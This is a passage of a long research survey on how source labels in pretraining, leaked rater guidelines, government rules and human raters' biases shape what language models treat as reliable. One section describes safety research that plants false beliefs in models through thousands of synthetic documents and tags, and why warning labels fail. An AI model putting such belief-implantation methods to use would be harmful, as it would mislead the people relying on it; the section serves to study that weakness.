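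But the junk in this experiment wasn't false. It came from the same generator as the useful text, and was junk only because its facts almost never recurred. When the researchers instead filled seven-eighths of the text with repeated facts about 1,000 people, the repetition did no harm. So the marker helped the model separate facts that recur from facts that don't. By that measure, a website that printed the same hoax in a hundred articles would look like a source worth learning from.

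### Web addresses in real pretraining

Several groups tried the idea on real web text in 2025. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo, which put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The loss excluded the domain name, so the model had to predict only the page's text. The last 10%, called the cooldown, used plain text so that the model would also work without domain names.

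A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten sets of test questions, against 55.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less text. Without the cooldown, the average dropped to 50.3% because the model had come to depend on the addresses.

They then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for all pages from one site. The average was again 56.7%. The model therefore gained nothing from seeing "wikipedia" or "gov" in an address. Marking which pages came from the same site was enough. Short topic labels written by another language model did almost as well, at 56.6%.

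Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared kinds of label on a model of similar size, using pages from FineWeb-Edu. With full web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for topic and format brought no gain, and neither did FineWeb-Edu's own quality scores, rounded to whole numbers. The quality scores' failure is surprising if one thinks of tags as trust labels, since a quality score is much closer to a judgement of trustworthiness than an address is. They also could not reproduce the MeCo result, finding that it scored the same as ordinary training. They suggest that the different data, model and testing software may be responsible.

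*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, revised the finding on quality scores. It used the same scores but kept the first decimal place, and got the same saving as with addresses. The table gives average scores on nine sets of test questions after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before each document | Possible labels | Average score | Tokens needed to match unlabelled training |
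|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Full web address | very many | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality score, whole numbers | 3 | 46.6% | no saving |
| Quality score, in tenths | a few dozen | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7% | no saving |
| Topic and format in free wording | unlimited | 47.3% | 80 billion |

The coarse score had so little effect partly because pages scoring below 3 had already been removed from the dataset, leaving only the labels 3, 4 and 5. The paper's conclusion is that labels need to be fine-grained. But the number of labels can't fully explain the results, since 576 combinations of topic and format had no effect while a few dozen quality scores helped. The differences are also small, around half a point to one point, and the results that beat ordinary training are averages of three runs, while the others may be from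 single runs. Using addresses and fine scores together brought no further gain.

They also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. Even the coarse quality score helped a little there, saving about 20 billion tokens. A model trained this way practises judging quality by the standard of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which imitates Llama 3's grades for educational value.

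### Why labels help with long prompts and hurt with short ones

In the first of these two studies, addresses improved the average score by 1.1 points when each test question followed five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when the question stood alone. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) suggest why in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a study with artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from 32 related grammars. They trained some models on the strings alone, and others on a mixture in which half the strings had labels identifying some or all of the rules used to generate them. They then gave every model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could finish it grammatically.

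When given five symbols, models trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. Those trained with labels for three of the five levels of rules succeeded 7% of the time, and those trained with labels for all five never did. With 25 symbols, the models trained with labels did slightly better, succeeding 88% of the time with three levels labelled and 83% with all five, compared with 82% without labels.

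The pattern makes sense if answering involves a guess about what kind of text the prompt belongs to. Write $s$ for a kind of source. The model's probability for an answer is then

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{prompt})$$

Labels make it easier to learn what each kind of source contains (the right-hand factor), but a model that is given the label gets less practice at working out the kind of source from the text (the left-hand factor). Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by reading the models' internal activations. After five symbols, the activations of models trained with the fuller labels held almost no information about which grammar was in use. After 50 or 100 symbols, the gap between these and the other models had largely closed. Five worked examples probably help a model trained with web addresses in the same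 way, by giving it enough text to recognise an exam.

The four studies are fairly consistent. A label helps if it sorts documents into groups whose differences are worth learning, and if the prompt later contains enough information to identify the right group. MeCo's cooldown presumably helps because it gives the model practice without labels. The failure to reproduce MeCo doesn't fit this pattern, but the gains are small enough that it may be noise.

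### Faster learning and better judgement

Source labels can have these effects without helping a model tell which sources are correct. In the washing machine example, addresses help the model keep the two answers about the hose port apart, because it can learn that "left" follows a forum address and "right" follows the address of a manual archive. When the question comes without an address, the model gives "left" a probability equal to its estimate that the question belongs on a forum. That estimate might be 0.1 if the question reads like an exam question and 0.9 if it reads like a complaint.

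Most of the test sets in these studies measure general knowledge and common sense. The exception is TruthfulQA, used by Gao and colleagues, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on 50% more text gave 37.8%, and so did a stricter quality filter. Addresses may therefore have helped only in the way that more training helps. The 3.3-point gain could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested at most 1,000 questions per task, with one training run per method.

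Gao and colleagues did find that their model associated addresses with better or worse answers. With the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, in front of the question, it got 60.9% on a test of common sense. With the address of the message board 4chan it got 53.6%, and with no address 54.7%. The parameters were the same each time, so at least some of the correct answers were available to the model even when it gave wrong ones. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com worked as well. (How finished models weigh sources named in a prompt is a separate matter, treated later.)

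A model can also learn to treat a tag as reliable when the text it marks is false but supported by enough other text in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could happen with conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

### Documents labelled as false

Warning a model that a document is false seems more direct than using a tag whose meaning the model has to learn. The clearest test comes from safety research that deliberately plants false beliefs in models to study how they behave when mistaken. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

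The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model uses this to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture with the pretraining loss. They usually plant one claim per model. They test 24 false claims, ranging from plausible (in 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour) to obviously false (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

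The method usually works. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F keeps to the higher figure when told that its training included something false, and when a second model argues against it for four turns. For most claims, the belief appears after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Flagrantly false claims take more documents, and the model abandons them more easily under scrutiny.

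The researchers rewrote the documents to test whether apparent credibility affected belief. Attributing the claims to well-known real people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, though the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

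The researchers then labelled the documents as false. One version opened with a sentence stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. These warnings reduced belief in the flagrant claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help, and neither did moving the warnings into chat conversations.

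When the researchers showed the model a labelled document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, it identified the disclaimer and classified the content as false. But it did not apply that understanding of the warning to what it learned from the same document in training.

One kind of label did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each with an instruction that listed the false claims, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents blocked the flagrant claims and weakened belief in the others on one test, but only the conversational version worked for every type of claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led training to change how the model plays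 a role without changing how it answers sincerely, but they did not test this explanation directly.

### Why a learned tag can work where a warning fails

The training loss may explain the failure. A warning adds words before a document but leaves its text unchanged, so the loss still penalizes the model for every token of the false text that it fails to predict. Training can lower that penalty by making "450°F" more probable after a warning, or by making it more probable everywhere. The ordinary web pages in the mixture will rarely mention oven temperatures for cake, so both changes fit the training data equally well, and the model isn't penalized for carrying the claim over to questions without a warning.

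In the experiment with random tags, other training text contradicted the definitions tagged as unreliable. A model that applied those definitions to the question documents, which held 5,000 questions about 1,000 people, got wrong answers and a higher loss, so it learned to heed the tag. By this account, the effect of a warning depends little on what its words mean and mainly on whether other training text contradicts the material that carries it. A small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues fits this account. They skipped the first stage of training and used the plain words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the names behind the "is" aliases better than those behind the "is not" aliases, but it showed no such difference on questions about those people's lives.

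The variety of claims in the training text probably matters as well. Slocum and colleagues trained each model on thousands of documents about one claim, which teaches that claim well but is a poor way to teach a general rule about the label on top. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many different false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag. Then they put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

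Sutradhar and Roger's tag encouraged belief rather than discouraging it, and the belief it produced was weaker under challenge than belief produced by separate training on a claim. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a general rule about a tag from many examples and apply it to new claims. They also mixed true claims into the tagged text to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood, which they evidently thought could happen.

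The instruction to pretend may work for a simpler reason than role-play. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend a claim is true already gives the false answers before any training. The loss on those conversations therefore starts low, which leaves little for training to change. This can't be the full explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false claims in advance, and the model still came to believe the plausible ones.

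A warning can have too little effect even when it is in the prompt rather than the training text. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models shifted towards a suggested answer even when the prompt listed its source's past accuracy as 0%.

Tags and warnings may differ less than these results suggest, because the learned tags only weakened the influence of bad definitions, and the experiments used different model sizes, kinds of text and measures of belief. A direct comparison would train a model on thousands of false claims under one standard warning, together with the correct answers, and then add new claims under the same warning. If the argument from the loss is right, the warning should then reduce the model's belief in the new claims. The argument also implies that a fact-checking article, which repeats a false claim but gives the true account beside it, is safer training text than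 a false article with a notice at the top.

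## Who tells human raters which sources to trust

After pretraining, people write answers, check them and choose between them, following rules about what a good answer looks like and where they may look things up. A developer such as Google or Anthropic usually hires a contractor to recruit hourly raters, and either company may write the rules. Much of what outsiders know about these rules comes from leaks.

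### The Surge AI spreadsheet

In July 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. It belonged to Surge AI, a company that hires people to produce and label training data, and listed the websites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's model Claude. Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, quotes Business Insider's report that workers could use more than 120 sites. They included ten American universities, the New England Journal of Medicine, the US National Archives, a list of UN treaties and Cambridge University Press. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 50 barred sites, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

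Workers could use the permitted sites when they wrote prompts and answers. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, Surge's project documents also covered making the model sound more human, avoiding offensive statements and citing documents more accurately.

Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that it had not known of the document until that day. Surge declined to comment on this point and closed the folder soon after the reporters contacted it. If Anthropic's account is right, a contractor chose the sources for a leading model's fine-tuning, and Anthropic could not have corrected for that choice because it did not know about the list.

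### Reliability or copyright

Surge probably didn't choose the sources in the spreadsheet for their accuracy. Permitting hospitals and a medical journal while barring Reddit would fit a ranking by reliability, but Surge also permitted Harvard, Cambridge University Press and Bloomberg while barring Stanford, Wiley and The Wall Street Journal. Tom's Guide suggests that licensing or copyright is the most likely reason, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over alleged misuse of its data.

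Copyright doesn't explain the whole list either. Many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on it. Perhaps Surge barred the sites whose owners it thought most likely to object, but that is a guess.

Publishers can also remove text at an earlier stage by objecting to its use. If a site blocks Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, Anthropic treats that as a signal to leave the site's future material out of training data. It does this whether the site is a careful medical journal or a hoax site.

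If the reason for the barred list was legal, its effect on the model depends on how the raters applied it. If they only wrote their answers from permitted sites, the model would be trained on fewer examples based on newspaper reporting or Reddit users' experience, but nothing in those examples would contradict the barred sites. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with random tags, the model discounted a source that other training text contradicted, but not one that was new to it. By analogy, leaving a newspaper out of the fine-tuning examples should do little to make the model treat it as less authoritative.

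The list would have a different effect if raters also marked answers down for citing a barred site. Suppose two equally accurate answers about a bank failure cite different sources, one Bloomberg and the other The Wall Street Journal. If three in four raters choose the Bloomberg answer because of the list, the reward model learns the same gap in score as if three in four had caught a wrong date in the Journal answer. Reinforcement learning would then steer the chatbot away from citing the Journal because of a lawyer's caution, not a fault in the answer. This is only a possibility. The project did cover citations, but the reports describe Surge's list as a guide to finding material, not as a grading penalty.

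Limiting which sources raters can consult also excludes some subject matter. In the washing machine example, a rater who is allowed to consult the misprinted manual but not the forum would mark the correct answer wrong.

### Google's rule on unfamiliar subjects

An approved source is of limited use to a rater who can't understand it. Until December 2024, people who rated Google's Gemini model for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, could skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Google then changed the rule. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on guidance that TechCrunch had seen, quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Google instead told raters to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field.

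Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that contractors could now skip a task only if the prompt or response was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed a special consent form. A contractor with no scientific background could no longer skip a question about cardiology. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to give the task to somebody better qualified.

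Suppose three people judge whether an answer about a heart drug is correct. One is a cardiologist who is right 95% of the time, and the other two guess, so each is right half the time. If the guessers skip the question, the verdict is right 95% of the time. If all three vote by majority, it is right only 72.5% of the time, because the two guessers can outvote the cardiologist.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since raters judge only the parts they understand. This is partly reasonable, because a rater who knows no medicine can still see that an answer ignores half the question, and if no cardiologist is available, skipping the answer leaves it unrated. Google could also use the notes to discount the two guesses in the example, but only if the notes stay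 attached to the ratings.

Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, taken together, they help it measure how well its systems are working. A company that measures its systems this way presumably uses the results to decide which version to release or which change to keep, so raters can influence a model indirectly even if none of their ratings enter its training data.

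### Pay, pace and what raters check

Several Google raters described their work to The Guardian in September 2025. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that one of them felt pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a newly diagnosed patient sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing. GlobalLogic paid its raters $16 to $21 an hour. Google repeated that their ratings help it measure its systems and don't directly affect its models.

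Complaints about pay and pace go back further. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg report that some contractors for Bard, as Gemini was then called, earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing answers at great speed. According to The Nation (2025), GlobalLogic workers published a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay parity and job security. The same article carries an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. That September, GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people, and AFP reports that several had complained about pay discrepancies. Conditions now vary. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026), four people who had worked for Uber's new AI training business say it paid better than their previous jobs of this kind, though the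 article also describes chaotic scheduling.

The pace affects which sources a rater consults, if any. A rater can judge at a glance whether an answer is clear and polite, but has to look up a drug dose. (How often raters get facts wrong is a separate matter, which researchers have measured.)

Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) gives the fullest description of the checking. It draws on interviews with journalists who rate answers through Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, for about $17 to $35 an hour. Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter, works mostly in 30-minute blocks and scores real conversations against a rubric. For a question about Hamlet's soliloquy, she checks that the answer is about the soliloquy and that its analysis "aligns with current thoughts on the subject". She looks up questions about science or mathematics.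 Her colleagues compared the job to spot-checking a news story for figures, names and stated facts. They also mark when a chatbot has relied on an incorrect source from the internet.

These raters are trained to check facts, and the work they describe sounds careful. But in half an hour, they can mostly establish only whether an answer agrees with the accounts a search turns up. If the usual account is wrong, a rater would probably reject an answer that corrects it, unless they had the time and knowledge to investigate further.

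### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI put in writing

Some companies publish a general statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI intended the first version of its statement, the *Model Spec* (2024), partly as guidance for the people who label its training data. For controversial topics, OpenAI preferred defaults that developers and users could change, and wrote that rules were not the right tool for deciding how a model should approach them.

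The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs the model to rely on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" for factual questions and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When there are several significant views, the model should give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

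OpenAI doesn't define a reliable source in that passage, so a rater who applied it would still have to decide which sources are reliable. A widely accepted view can also conflict with the evidence. In the mid-1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while two Australian researchers had good evidence that a bacterium was responsible. Someone rating an answer about ulcers then would have had to choose between the rule's two criteria, acceptance and evidence.

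OpenAI has since updated the text. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. In it, OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

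Anthropic took a different route with the constitution it published in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith call *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and say that all other guidance should be consistent with it. They wrote it mainly for the model to read. During training, Claude uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so Anthropic doesn't rely on human feedback alone (Fortune, 2026). Under the constitution, Claude should be truthful and calibrated, meaning no more confident than the evidence supports. One reason Anthropic gives, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them.

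Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. For instance, it asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites but leaves the model to recognise them. When a model revises its own answers, it relies largely on pretraining to judge which sources are reliable, so a misconception it learned there may survive. Language models that grade web pages for quality filters have the same weakness. Even if a constitution has final authority, a company can't apply it to a contractor's spreadsheet that the company doesn't know about.

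xAI, Elon Musk's company, calls its raters tutors. Business Insider reported in February 2025, as Musk Watch recalls, that xAI had told them to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, adds two details from the same documents. xAI's model, Grok, should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. OpenAI has a similar rule against "false neutrality". The two companies therefore agree that some questions have one right answer, and what matters is who decides which questions those are. The errors named in the reports of xAI's instructions are ones that conservatives usually attribute to the left.

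xAI has also told Grok directly which sources to doubt, through the system prompt, a set of instructions that a model reads before every conversation. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and VentureBeat described critics' fears that the company was bending its model to a political agenda. That June, after Grok had used information from the watchdog group Media Matters, Musk told it publicly that its sourcing was "terrible" and that an update was coming. In July, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported, xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

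A system prompt is easy to change, and xAI, which publishes Grok's, was revising it daily that July. Raters' judgements become part of the model's parameters, where nobody can find and delete them as they could a line in a prompt. Yet xAI's instructions to its tutors, which probably have a more lasting effect than the system prompt, became public only because a journalist obtained them.

Written instructions may also be a poor guide to how a finished model behaves. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness covering hundreds of political stances. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. These models are now old, and Anthropic designed the test its own model did well on, though it released the test for others to run. If the result holds, Grok treated the two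 political sides about as evenly as Claude did, despite very different instructions. An even-handed model could still be inaccurate, describing both sides of a dispute in the same tone but getting the facts wrong for each.

### Rules from governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets conditions on the language models federal agencies may buy. Under the heading of "truth-seeking", it requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires ideological neutrality, bans systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and describes diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025 the White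 House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

The order covers only federal purchases, but a developer that trains one model for all its customers can't easily limit a federal requirement to the government's version. The order lists no approved sources, so a company that wants to comply has to decide what its raters should count as neutral. The order gives uneven guidance on this, because it calls for neutrality but names only one ideology as a danger. Anthropic published its even-handedness test under this kind of political pressure, although it says it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order.

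China regulates the sources themselves. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI services. Developers must assess a source before collecting data from it, and may not use it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy" information. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, later adopted the committee's approach and took effect on 1 November 2025.

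Because the threshold applies to whole sources, a forum where six posts in every hundred break the rules is excluded entirely, however accurate the other 94 are. Excluding rumours, which are one of the forbidden categories, might help accuracy. But the rules also forbid material that the government considers a danger to state power or national unity, whether or not it is true. OpenAI's Model Spec uses the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 as its example of a subject a model must not evade, whereas a frank description of them on a Chinese website would count towards that site's share of illegal content.

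### What a shared standard gains and loses

Without written rules, each rater applies a private standard. Futurism describes another Surge document, a set of safety guidelines last updated in July 2024, that shows how fine the distinctions can be. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. It should not answer somebody who asks how to break into an office building, though it may give a general, high-level explanation of how people avoid security. Two sensible people could easily decide these cases differently, and a model trained on both sets of ratings would get a mixed signal. (Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research.)

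Published rules also make a company easier to hold to account. OpenAI argues that publishing them lets outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or deliberate, and means that any change to the rules has to be explicit. For example, people could read and object to Grok's instruction about the media because xAI had published the system prompt. The argument is weaker for raters' instructions. OpenAI says the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction, and the public learned of the Surge list, Google's skip rule and xAI's tutor documents through journalists.

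Snoswell objects that no model is neutral. Developers write down the stances they prefer, reviewers grade answers by them, and the company's values end up in the model. He would rather companies admit this than claim objectivity. His argument is strongest for moral and political questions. Factual questions are different because a rule can be right or wrong, and the drawback of a shared standard there is that it leads raters to make the same mistakes.

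Suppose five raters check the same answer, each using a different source, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If a rule instead requires all five to use one approved source that is right 90% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, all five agree on the same wrong verdict, and a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality has no reason to check again.

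The rule still helps if only one rater sees each answer, since accuracy then rises from 80% to 90%. It also helps if raters choosing their own sources would mostly consult the same few search results, because their errors would not be independent anyway. Both conditions are probably common in paid rating work, so approved lists may well do more good than harm on average. When they do harm, they produce consistent errors, which are the hardest kind for training to overcome. In Krestnikov's experiments with small models, the correct answer kept an advantage when errors were random but lost it when they followed one consistent false rule.

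A developer could keep most of the benefit by recording which source each rater used. If the approved source later turned out to be wrong on some point, the developer could find the ratings that relied on it and collect new ones.

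## How human raters judge whether an answer is correct

A list of approved sources does little for accuracy unless raters look things up. A rater who is short of time may instead judge an answer by how confident it sounds, how long and polished it is, or whether it cites anything.

### What a rater sees and how long a check takes

A rater usually sees a question and two answers, without the names of the models that wrote them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that collected such comparisons for chatbots that can search the web. Visitors typed their own questions and read two answers side by side. They could click on the citations but did not have to open any sources before voting. They could vote that A was better, that B was better, that the two were tied, or that both were bad.

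Paid raters often get a form with more specific questions. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to read a prompt and two answers and mark whether each answer had any of ten kinds of error. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check for factual errors. Some prompts included a whole news article. Workers earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

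For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired five people with advanced degrees, mostly in computer science, to compare research reports written by AI systems. The raters took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also had to flag irrelevant passages, judge coverage, and check five to eight central claims in each report against the cited evidence. At their average pay of $31 an hour, a 90-minute comparison cost about $47, so 100,000 of them would cost $4.7 million.

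### How a confident tone hides errors

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The estimate covers only errors that the first group noticed.

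The second experiment varied the tone. An instruction told the models either to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to answer assertively and persuasively, as if they knew it well. The raters saw only the answers, not the instruction. Changing the tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

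| Instruction to the model | Errors reported by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported about half as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found at least as many. Crowd workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers. The researchers found the fewest there, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex vocabulary had no comparable effect on the number of errors crowd workers reported.

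The researchers' percentages correspond to only 12 errors in 59 ordinary answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so assertive answers may not really contain more errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But for both types of answer, the gap between their figures and the crowd's is much too wide to be due to chance.

Raters let their general impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. In one study, researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, as an attention check. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate than usual, yet raters marked more factual errors in them. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found fault with all of it.

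Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't prove that raters reward confidence, since better answers may also sound more confident. Filling in an error checklist first made raters' overall scores reflect the errors more closely, though this helps only with errors the rater has found.

### Length and citations

Later research has concentrated on length and citations, which are easier to count than tone. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks in 2025 and added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each cue they wanted to measure:

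$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $d$ is the standardised difference between the answers in some feature, such as length, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the preference for that feature. If the models are equally strong and $\gamma$ is zero, each answer wins half the time.

For length, $\gamma$ was 0.33, so an answer one unit longer on the scale would beat an equally strong rival 58% of the time. When the question asked for a single fact, $\gamma$ for length was 0.16, which lowers the figure to 54%. For the number of citations, $\gamma$ was 0.21, which corresponds to 55%.

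Visitors gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for ones that supported the claim. The researchers used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, both equivalent to a win rate of about 57%. Many of the irrelevant pages covered a related subject or differed only subtly from the claim, so a visitor would have had to read the page to notice the mismatch. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

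Visitors also slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or updated too slowly to cover news. For one question about sport, the preferred answer cited a news outlet with more recent information than the Wikipedia article used in the rejected answer.

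These are all correlations, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a randomised experiment. Each of 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which were either relevant search results or links taken at random from other participants' questions. The website added the links after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not have improved it.

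Citations raised participants' trust in an answer, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking in this experiment meant only holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. When people did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73). However, sceptical people are more likely to check, so seeing the address may not be what lowered their trust.

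People most want sources for medical claims. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 participants which sentence in a pair from Wikipedia needed a citation more. Participants chose medical statements over those from each of the seven other categories, 57% to 76% of the time. An irrelevant citation could therefore be especially reassuring in a medical answer, although neither experiment tested this.

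### Two studies that disagree about citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. In 12,249 comparisons, researchers choosing between two answers to a scientific question preferred fewer but more varied citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of citations went with a rise of 1.8 percentage points in an answer's chance of being chosen, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a fall of 3.5 points. In 169 comparisons by people with PhDs, the corresponding figures were a rise of 11.7 points and a fall of 6.5.

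Part of the disagreement comes from how the two analyses define "more citations". Hou and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources:

$$C_D = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites eight papers once each has an entropy of 3. If it cites each of them twice, the entropy is still 3 but the number of citations has doubled. Because their model includes both measures, the 3.5-point penalty applies to extra citations that add no variety. An answer that cites a new paper usually gains on one measure and loses on the other.

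The votes support this reading. They come from SciArena, a website that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built for comparing models on questions about research literature. Zhao and colleagues analysed the votes without separating the number of citations from their variety, and found a very slight preference for more citations. Their method closely resembles the one used for Search Arena, so their coefficients make a fairer comparison.

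| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | members of the public | mainly published researchers |
| More citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
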